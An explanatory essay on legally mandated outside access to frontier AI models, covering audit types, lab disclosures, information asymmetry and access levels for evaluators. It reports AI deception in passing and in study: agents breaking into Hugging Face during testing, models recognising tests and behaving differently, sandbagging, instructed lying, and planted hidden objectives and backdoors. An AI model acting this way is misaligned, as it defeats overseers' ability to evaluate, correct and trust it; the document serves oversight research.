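# Mandated access for independent researchers and evaluators as a check on incumbent AI labs

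## What does it mean to require AI developers to let outsiders examine their models?

Mandated access is a legal duty on a company that develops artificial intelligence to let outsiders examine its models, its internal records or the data on how people use its products. Companies can also grant access voluntarily, but they can then withdraw it. Proposals for a legal duty mostly concern the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. They are usually modelled on Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers approved by a regulator request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. Supporters of a similar rule for AI want outsiders to find dangers that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Some also want to narrow the gap in knowledge about AI between the leading companies and everyone else, which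 sometimes calls for a different law.

### An invented case

Suppose four university researchers study whether AI models hide their mistakes from the people who supervise them. They learn from a newspaper that engineers at a leading developer have used a new model inside the company for three months. The researchers want to test that model before its public release, in a version without the safeguards that make it refuse sensitive requests, because refusals would mask what it can do. They also want the logs of the model's work for the engineers and an hour with the staff who ran the company's own tests.

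Today the developer can refuse all of this without giving a reason. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, but a duty to publish a safety framework does not give a university team access to a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mentions "appropriate" access for outside evaluations but does not specify what that means in practice, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out.

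The developer can also agree on its own terms, such as picking the questions, allowing one week and asking to read the paper before it appears. Something like this happened in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers kept to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

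If the team waited for the release, it could pay for an account like any customer, but the terms might let the company close that account because of the tests the team planned to run. For this reason, some people have proposed a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects good-faith research from lawsuits and account closures.

A well-drafted mandate would stop the developer from deciding at its own discretion who gets access. Outside researchers would apply under published criteria, and the developer would have to open the model by a deadline or justify a refusal on grounds listed in the law. It could not block the researchers from publishing their findings. But a statute that required only "access for independent experts" would still let the developer choose the expert, the version of the model and the timing.

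It also matters how much outsiders must prove before they get access. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found that parties in lawsuits over automated systems have to show why they need evidence, and often cannot do so without already having it. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. A university team would face the same problem if it had to prove what was wrong with an unreleased model before examining it.

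### Developers, researchers, evaluators and auditors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the group changes as the field advances. An incumbent is one of the few frontier developers that already lead the market. The distinction matters because a law will normally cover every developer above some threshold, and a newcomer that crosses it takes on the same duties as a much richer incumbent.

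Policy debates tend to lump together three kinds of outsiders who examine models. An independent researcher, usually at a university or nonprofit, chooses the research question and publishes the answer. An evaluator tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard or law and reports the result.

In the invented case, an evaluator might measure how often the model conceals an error across five hundred coding tasks. An auditor would start from the developer's published promise to test for concealment, then check the records to see whether anyone ran the tests and what the company did when the model failed. The university team might ask a question that neither the evaluator nor the auditor set out to answer, such as whether the model conceals more from junior engineers than from senior ones.

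Evaluators, auditors and researchers need different rights. Evaluators need access to the model early enough for a bad result to delay the release. Auditors can do little with a model alone, and need documents, staff to question and a standard that a company could fail. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a company claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system, verifying the claim has limited value. For researchers, the freedom to choose the question, publish without permission and keep their accounts after they publish often matters more than deeper access.

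Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that scrutiny by academics, journalists and nonprofits does not conventionally count as auditing, although it has exposed many of the worst known failures of automated systems. A law written for auditors can therefore leave out researchers.

### Who counts as an outsider

Auditors describe independence in terms that are not used consistently. In a first-party audit, a company reviews its own product. In a second-party audit, as Raji and colleagues define it, the reviewer is the other party to a contract, such as a customer who checks a supplier. In a third-party audit, the reviewer is an "ostensibly" independent body. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies "second-party" to contractors who assess models for developers, and many people would call those contractors third parties.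 It is safer to ignore these labels and ask whether the reviewer is on the developer's staff, works under a contract that the developer pays for, or has no tie to the developer.

A company's staff know its system best and can fix the problems they find, but the company decides what to disclose. A contractor brings an outside perspective, but the client may still decide what they examine. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job applicants, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a first-party one when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards.

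Independent outsiders can raise questions that nobody else, including the government, thought to ask. The US standards agency NIST had access to face recognition systems and tested them regularly for years, but it began measuring differences between demographic groups only after outsiders published Gender Shades, a study of commercial products that classify faces by gender. Its tests then showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

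### What a developer can open

"Access to the model" covers only part of what outsiders ask for. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a developer could share, from a model's internal activity to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. Most fall under one of these headings:

| What the developer opens | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer does |
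| Unreleased model | Test it before the public gets it, including versions with few safeguards |
| Weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | Study the internal activity behind an answer, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training records | Check the sources of the data, the computing power and the behaviour of earlier versions |
| Logs | Reconstruct what a model did, and when |
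| Staff | Compare written policy with what people actually do |
| Usage data | See what people and firms use the system for, and where it goes wrong |

Mandates can also differ in how much of the model they let outsiders examine, from outputs alone (black-box access) to weights and internal activity (white-box access).

Developers do not hold all the information that outsiders may need. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, about how a developer built a model, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. The organisations that deploy the model hold any downstream information that exists, but often nobody collects it, even when the developer deploys its own system. A right to see records is of little use if nobody keeps them, so a law that aims at real-world harm may first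 have to require record-keeping.

Outsiders also need the means to use what the developer gives them access to. Cen and colleagues list seven things that one side of a dispute has and the other lacks: models, data, documentation and logs, but also expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A university with the right to study a frontier model's weights might not own a computer able to run the model.

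### Two aims

The obvious purpose of mandated access is to find dangers, such as a model that can plan a cyberattack, a safeguard that fails in certain languages or a company that skips its own tests.

The other purpose is to reduce information asymmetry, the economists' term for one side of a deal or policy debate knowing much more than the other. Outsiders cannot close this gap by building their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and adds that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. So a legislator drafting a rule, a hospital choosing a product and a start-up deciding what to build all depend on what the incumbents choose to tell them. The gap can also reward careless companies. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which careful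 developers pay for safety work, careless ones make similar claims at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

Often one law would serve both purposes. They come apart over how many people get in and what those people may publish.

There is a good case for using a few embedded evaluators to find dangers. They work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, so they can examine models that the public has never seen. They report in confidence to the board or a regulator, either of which can act. But if their findings stay confidential, the hospital and the start-up learn nothing. Giving hundreds of outsiders a right to query models and publish the results would help them more, even with much shallower access. Yet those outsiders would miss any danger that shows up only in an internal system, and some of their findings would be unsafe to publish. Goyal and colleagues describe the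 choice as a spectrum, with a small group of embedded evaluators at one end and a large body of more independent auditors with limited access at the other.

As one compromise, Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else could get a redacted or summarised version. That looks sufficient for finding dangers. Whether it also narrows the knowledge gap depends on what is redacted.

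### How the idea developed

Outsiders were scrutinising algorithms before the current generation of AI models, but the argument for a right of access took a clear form in 2022. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, from children's products to nursing homes and company accounts, and found that all of them gave the auditor some way to see confidential information, unlike AI oversight. They called the lack of access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. They rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, since access can run through an intermediary. NIST, for example, protected companies' face recognition models by having the companies run them through a custom interface. Raji and colleagues also criticised the Digital Services Act for limiting outside access to academics, and wanted law firms, public interest groups and journalists to qualify too.

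In March 2024 over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter on independent evaluation of AI. The organisers explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that they wanted companies to protect good-faith research voluntarily, and that they had in mind models already on the market. They did not ask for mandated access, though people sometimes cite the letter as a call for it. The letter would not have covered the invented team's unreleased model.

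The California report followed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues took no side on any particular bill, but they called third-party assessment essential and credited it with three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or hires. Their diverse backgrounds and disciplines help uncover blind spots. They are also independent, with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

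The argument is persuasive for outside scrutiny in general but weaker as a defence of any particular scheme, because no one scheme has all the strengths. Thousands of people can probe a public interface, but no lab will let thousands of people work alongside its engineers. A law that admitted two or three approved firms might secure independence, if the rules on payment were right, but it would lose nearly all of the scale and much of the diversity.

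By September 2026 AI companies were calling for embedded evaluators. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, welcomed the idea and set terms for it. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no frontier company to own them, and their pay not to depend on their findings. They also want several evaluation organisations in each lab, and openness about methods, findings and the access evaluators had, to serve public knowledge as well as safety. That month CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from a civil liberties group in Washington, warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

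Legislators have begun moving to require outside access to AI models rather than leave it to developers' discretion. In July 2026 Massachusetts senators approved a rule that would require developers of the most capable models to let independent evaluators check them for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the bill dies unless both chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027. The provision as he describes it covers evaluators, so a university team pursuing its own research question would still need the developer's permission.

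## What do the leading labs know that outsiders do not?

The university team in the invented case wanted an unreleased model, its logs and an hour with the company's testers. Outsiders also don't know simpler facts about models they use every day, such as how much computing power it took to train them. In November and December 2026, two incumbents, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), published some of these facts, which showed that a few common assumptions were wrong.

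### What two labs disclosed in late 2026

Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations that chips perform). California and New York use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models under their laws, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Since Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model, the largest ones may have used more, as a reply under the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

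Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published a record of its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers measure this skill by the model's loss, where lower is better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right next piece. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, or about 47%.

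Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released pretraining loss figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could calculate how fast the company had been improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI's staff could see the acceleration from the start, nine months before outsiders got the figures.

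OpenAI acknowledges that the figures rest on a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

Kaplan's post also gave outsiders a rare look at unreleased Anthropic models. The company scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale in November, scored 179.4. Anthropic already had a model in September that scored 181.8, and by November its best internal model had reached 186.3. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph of the same index. At that rate, the best internal model was about three months ahead of Fable 5.2.

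OpenAI had a similar reserve. In November it held an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two companies made these disclosures at times they chose. A group of researchers centred at Stanford has scored a wider set of developers since October 2023 on 100 indicators of transparency. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, and a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers the first two editions, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers the third.

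| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports on the same 100 indicators |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter |

The 2025 edition had harder questions, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, and it included some companies for the first time, so the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 does not prove that the average company stopped disclosing 18 facts. The harder questions are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, or Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

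Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. AIgazine describes IBM as the only company that gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it probably loses less by publishing. The index's scorers also give credit for what a company publishes and cannot check it against internal records.

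### How the gap helps incumbents win customers

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains what happens when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital that wants an AI system to summarise patient records.

Suppose a careful developer's system is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital and costs $80,000 to supply. A careless developer's system is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. If the hospital cannot tell the two apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most $70,000. The careful developer cannot cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. The hospital then realizes that only careless developers remain and offers no more than $40,000.

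Akerlof noted that brand names are one solution to this problem. The hospital can buy from a company it has heard of, because it can reasonably assume that a serious failure in a product with millions of users would have reached the newspapers. A start-up with an equally safe system has no such record and cannot build one without customers. The incumbent can therefore charge for quality that the start-up also offers but cannot prove.

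Reputation should matter most to buyers for safety and reliability, and least for everyday performance. A hospital can try a system on its own records for a month and will notice if the summaries are poor. But it is unlikely to discover an error that occurs once in fifty thousand records, and it cannot see whether the developer tested for such errors.

Published test scores are a weak substitute for reputation. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly, and that companies have stopped publishing their results. Specialists also have trouble measuring models. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that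 the abilities they study are getting harder to measure.

### How rivals and investors misjudge what is feasible

Competitors decide which research to fund partly by guessing what has worked elsewhere. In 2025 many outsiders believed that pretraining had run its course. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post from that time, urged people who believed this to push back their forecasts for human-level AI. OpenAI's record suggests that these outsiders were right about the company's recent past. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. But outsiders could not tell whether the method had reached its limit or one company had run into trouble. A rival that cut its pretraining budget in response to OpenAI's slow progress would have been badly placed when that progress resumed in 2026.

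Errors about computing power can mislead investors in either direction. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could raise. Yet Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending covers much more than final training runs, including experiments and serving customers.

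Either figure alone would mislead an investor, since the first makes catching up look cheap and the second makes it look hopeless. To estimate what a newcomer needs, the investor would have to know how much of the spending goes to experiments, training and serving customers. Labs have mostly kept that private, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computing power and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

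### Why companies do not disclose everything

In theory, the gap should close without any law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. If five developers have models that pass a safety test 95, 80, 65, 50 and 35 per cent of the time, and none publishes its result, buyers assume each model scores the average, 65. The developer with 95 therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 57.5 from the other four, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The same reasoning leads the developers with 65 and then 50 to publish, after which buyers can infer that the one still silent has the worst result.

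The argument holds only if publishing costs nothing and buyers know that the seller has a result, can trust the result if the seller publishes it, and can draw the right conclusion if the seller doesn't. Few of these conditions hold for AI developers.

Publishing helps a company's competitors. Pachocki wrote that the loss figures give them "a clearer picture of where we stand". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar admission about computing power. A company with a fairly good result may therefore also stay silent, so buyers can no longer assume that silence means the worst.

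A company may also have no result to publish because it never ran the test, so buyers cannot treat its silence as an admission of a bad result. This gives the company a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. A law that required companies to disclose existing results would strengthen that reason unless it also required the tests.

Even honestly reported numbers can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token without making them better at prediction. Anthropic's comparison on the capabilities index is also flawed, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at publicly available settings.

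Events in late 2026 partly fit the theory. After OpenAI published its record, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan did so four days later, calling this "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure had drawn attention to Anthropic's silence. But OpenAI published after months of rapid improvement and had released no such record during the flat years. Pachocki said the reason was that shared safety measures were urgent, and he may well be sincere. Still, a company that chooses when to disclose can wait for good results, while a legal duty to disclose regularly would make it report the bad years too.

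### How the gap becomes policy power

The companies that legislators want to regulate hold many of the facts needed to write the rules. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier models, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, a tenth of that. The public did not learn until December that most of the year's Claude models fell below the original threshold. IT之家 also reports McCandlish's view that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

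Anthropic was not obviously acting in its own interest. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. But legislators had to wait for Anthropic to volunteer the information, and they cannot easily check it. Other people had based plans on the old assumption. backslashN worries that proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and that dangerous models may soon need much less computing power than those plans assume.

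The companies also propose what to measure. Pachocki suggested common limits on development, based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o1.

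Outsiders can follow that objection because OpenAI had published its losses. They are less able to assess another of Kaplan's arguments, that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning and make models less safe. Kaplan cited automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. To judge whether size explains the difference, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic trained all four. A legislator choosing between the two proposals would be relying on evidence from companies that the rule would bind.

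Independent experts could help, but many have ties to the leading labs. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of those companies' models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

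This distrust limits the power the labs gain from their knowledge. If nobody can verify a company's warning about its own models, officials may dismiss a true warning as easily as a self-serving one. Olson concludes that the lack of trust makes swift oversight unlikely. Verification would also help the labs when they are telling the truth.

### How much outsiders can find out anyway

Technical knowledge spreads quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months, and their developers often describe how they built them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining techniques used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

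Attentive outsiders can also infer a good deal from public remarks. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump in OpenAI's record matches what was already common knowledge. Observers knew that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. This is a fair objection to treating the speed-up as a revelation. But gw made the argument after seeing the numbers and offers it only as a hypothesis to beat. Before November, an investor could have suspected the change but could not have measured it.

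The lead in technical know-how therefore looks temporary, though an incumbent can renew it with each unreleased model. Knowledge about a particular company's conduct spreads less easily. A start-up can learn how to train its own model from one it downloads from a Chinese developer, but the hospital can't use that download to learn how often Claude or ChatGPT fails, or which tests their makers skipped. Outsiders need access to records and staff to find that out. Such knowledge is also the least useful to a competitor building a rival model.

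The labs themselves do not know some of what outsiders want to know. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to around 0.7 but admits he does not know what they will be. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased November model. Outsiders with a right to inspect a company's files cannot find answers there that nobody has, but if they can run their own experiments on its models, they might find some of those answers before the company does.

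## How much access do outsiders need?

How far inside a lab's models outsiders need to see depends on what they want to test, though campaigners for access tend to assume that deeper is better. The evidence supports that assumption for some questions, such as whether a model is lying. For others, such as whether a model treats two groups of people differently, a few thousand extra test requests are more useful than a view of its internal activity.

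### What a tester can establish at each depth

With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. This is enough to prove that a danger exists. If the university team in the invented case catches the model hiding one error, the team has shown that the model can hide errors. Black-box testing gives much weaker evidence that a danger is absent. A tester who drew hospital records at random would need about 150,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 50,000. Backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger, are even harder to find. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is one of 125 trillion possibilities.

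Some black-box testers get far more access than paying customers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes in black-box access model versions without safety training, snapshots from earlier in training, the option to switch off filters, and the chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading the chain of thought helps testers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, researchers have also learned much of what they know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, from reading it. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable text, so a legal right to see the reasoning could become less useful.

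Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which allow a more precise estimate from the same number of requests. The taxonomy also counts retraining the model on the tester's own data as grey-box access. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge, and brief retraining can reveal it. This gives the tester a better idea of how much a determined attacker could get from the model.

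White-box access lets the tester read and alter all of the model's internal activity. The tester can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, to search systematically for inputs that trigger a given behaviour. On open-weight models, researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviours that ordinary requests did not reveal. But according to the taxonomy, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The case for it at the leading labs therefore relies on results from other models.

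That case has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Sending more requests does not help if the model recognises them all as tests, but its internal activity might show that it has recognised them. Apollo Research is preparing to work inside labs, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on who does the testing.

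Outside-the-box access covers the company's staff, its training data, its own test results, and the instructions and tools it gives the model. An outsider can use these to establish what the company knew and did, which the model's internal activity cannot show. They also help explain test results. If a model declines a dangerous question, its standing instructions may show that the developer told it to. The level of detail makes a large difference. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, METR could have checked that for itself. Documents cannot replace tests, however, because they will not mention a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about.

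### From one argument to three levels

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in their 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that testers who can only send requests to a model miss failures and struggle to check what the company reports about it. They also argued that companies could give deeper access without handing over the weights, either through a controlled interface or by inviting testers on site. The leading labs have since accepted deeper access in principle, and the dispute is now about how much access to give and who sets the terms.

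Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the argument experimental support in 2025. They planted a hidden objective in a language model and had teams search for it in what they called an auditing game. As Goyal and colleagues summarise the result, a team that had the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team that could only send requests to the model did not. This is suggestive, but it leaves open whether the successful team found the objective through the weights or the training data. If it was the data, the game is better evidence for outside-the-box access than for white-box access. Only one team was limited to sending requests, so its failure may also be partly due to skill or luck.

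*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* turned these ideas into three levels of access that a contract or a regulator could cite. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: versions with and without safeguards, chain of thought | Grey-box: word probabilities, retraining on the tester's data, responses of the safety filters | White-box: all internal activity, gradients, retraining towards any goal the tester sets |
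| Documents | The model's instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings of the model's tools | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large jump in capability | Release depends on the result |

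The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice. Companies have often given much less. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Time also limits the value of everything else in the table, because evaluators with five days cannot read a thousand pages of test reports or build a new test when the first one fails. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer requests to get a firm result. But according to the taxonomy, one kind of access probably cannot generally replace another. Backdoors, for example, remain very hard to find by black-box methods even for a tester who has the entire training set.

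Its conclusion that the second level is "clearly within reach" for the labs is plausible, since OpenAI and others have at various times offered most of the model access it involves. The levels are a matter of judgement. They draw on earlier literature, conversations with experts and the wording of the EU code, and Casper is a co-author, so they do not independently confirm the 2024 argument.

The levels also centre on evaluations done shortly before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. Even complete access to the weights would not let evaluators check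 that coverage.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The first of their four levels matches the best current practice. At the second, which is their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider this technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Deeper access usually comes with greater confidence, but an auditor who reads a model's internal activity through an interface controlled by the developer still has to trust that interface.

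### What Goyal, Cen and Ho measured

None of these schemes shows how much a tester gains from each additional step of access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They also varied two other resources that a mandate could grant: the number of queries an auditor may send and the auditor's computing power.

In each of their three audits, a small neural network called a probe served as the auditor. The researchers trained probes with different amounts of access and computing power, ran every combination 64 times, and compared how well the probes did. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), from the output back towards the input. The researchers measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

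| | Fairness | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the real response, or the response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 for each model |
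| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness audit, the researchers measured the average error in the estimated gap, where 0.10 is ten percentage points. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can be estimated from those outputs alone.

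For the other two audits, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe for falsified responses had access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

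The lie-detection audit used full-sized language models that had judged simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. For instance, when Llama was told to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it described Bishkek as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. Access to a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layer, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 replies, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 replies. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

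The results behind these averages differed widely between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, so a legal minimum for access that was generous for Gemma would have been too low for Mistral.

The probes also did badly on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user who claimed to be building a weapon asked a hazardous multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer it did not believe. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More training data often lowered scores on the new kinds of lies, and in the weapon setting so did access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect instructions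 to lie. That would be a serious problem for the university team, since nobody instructs a model to hide its coding errors.

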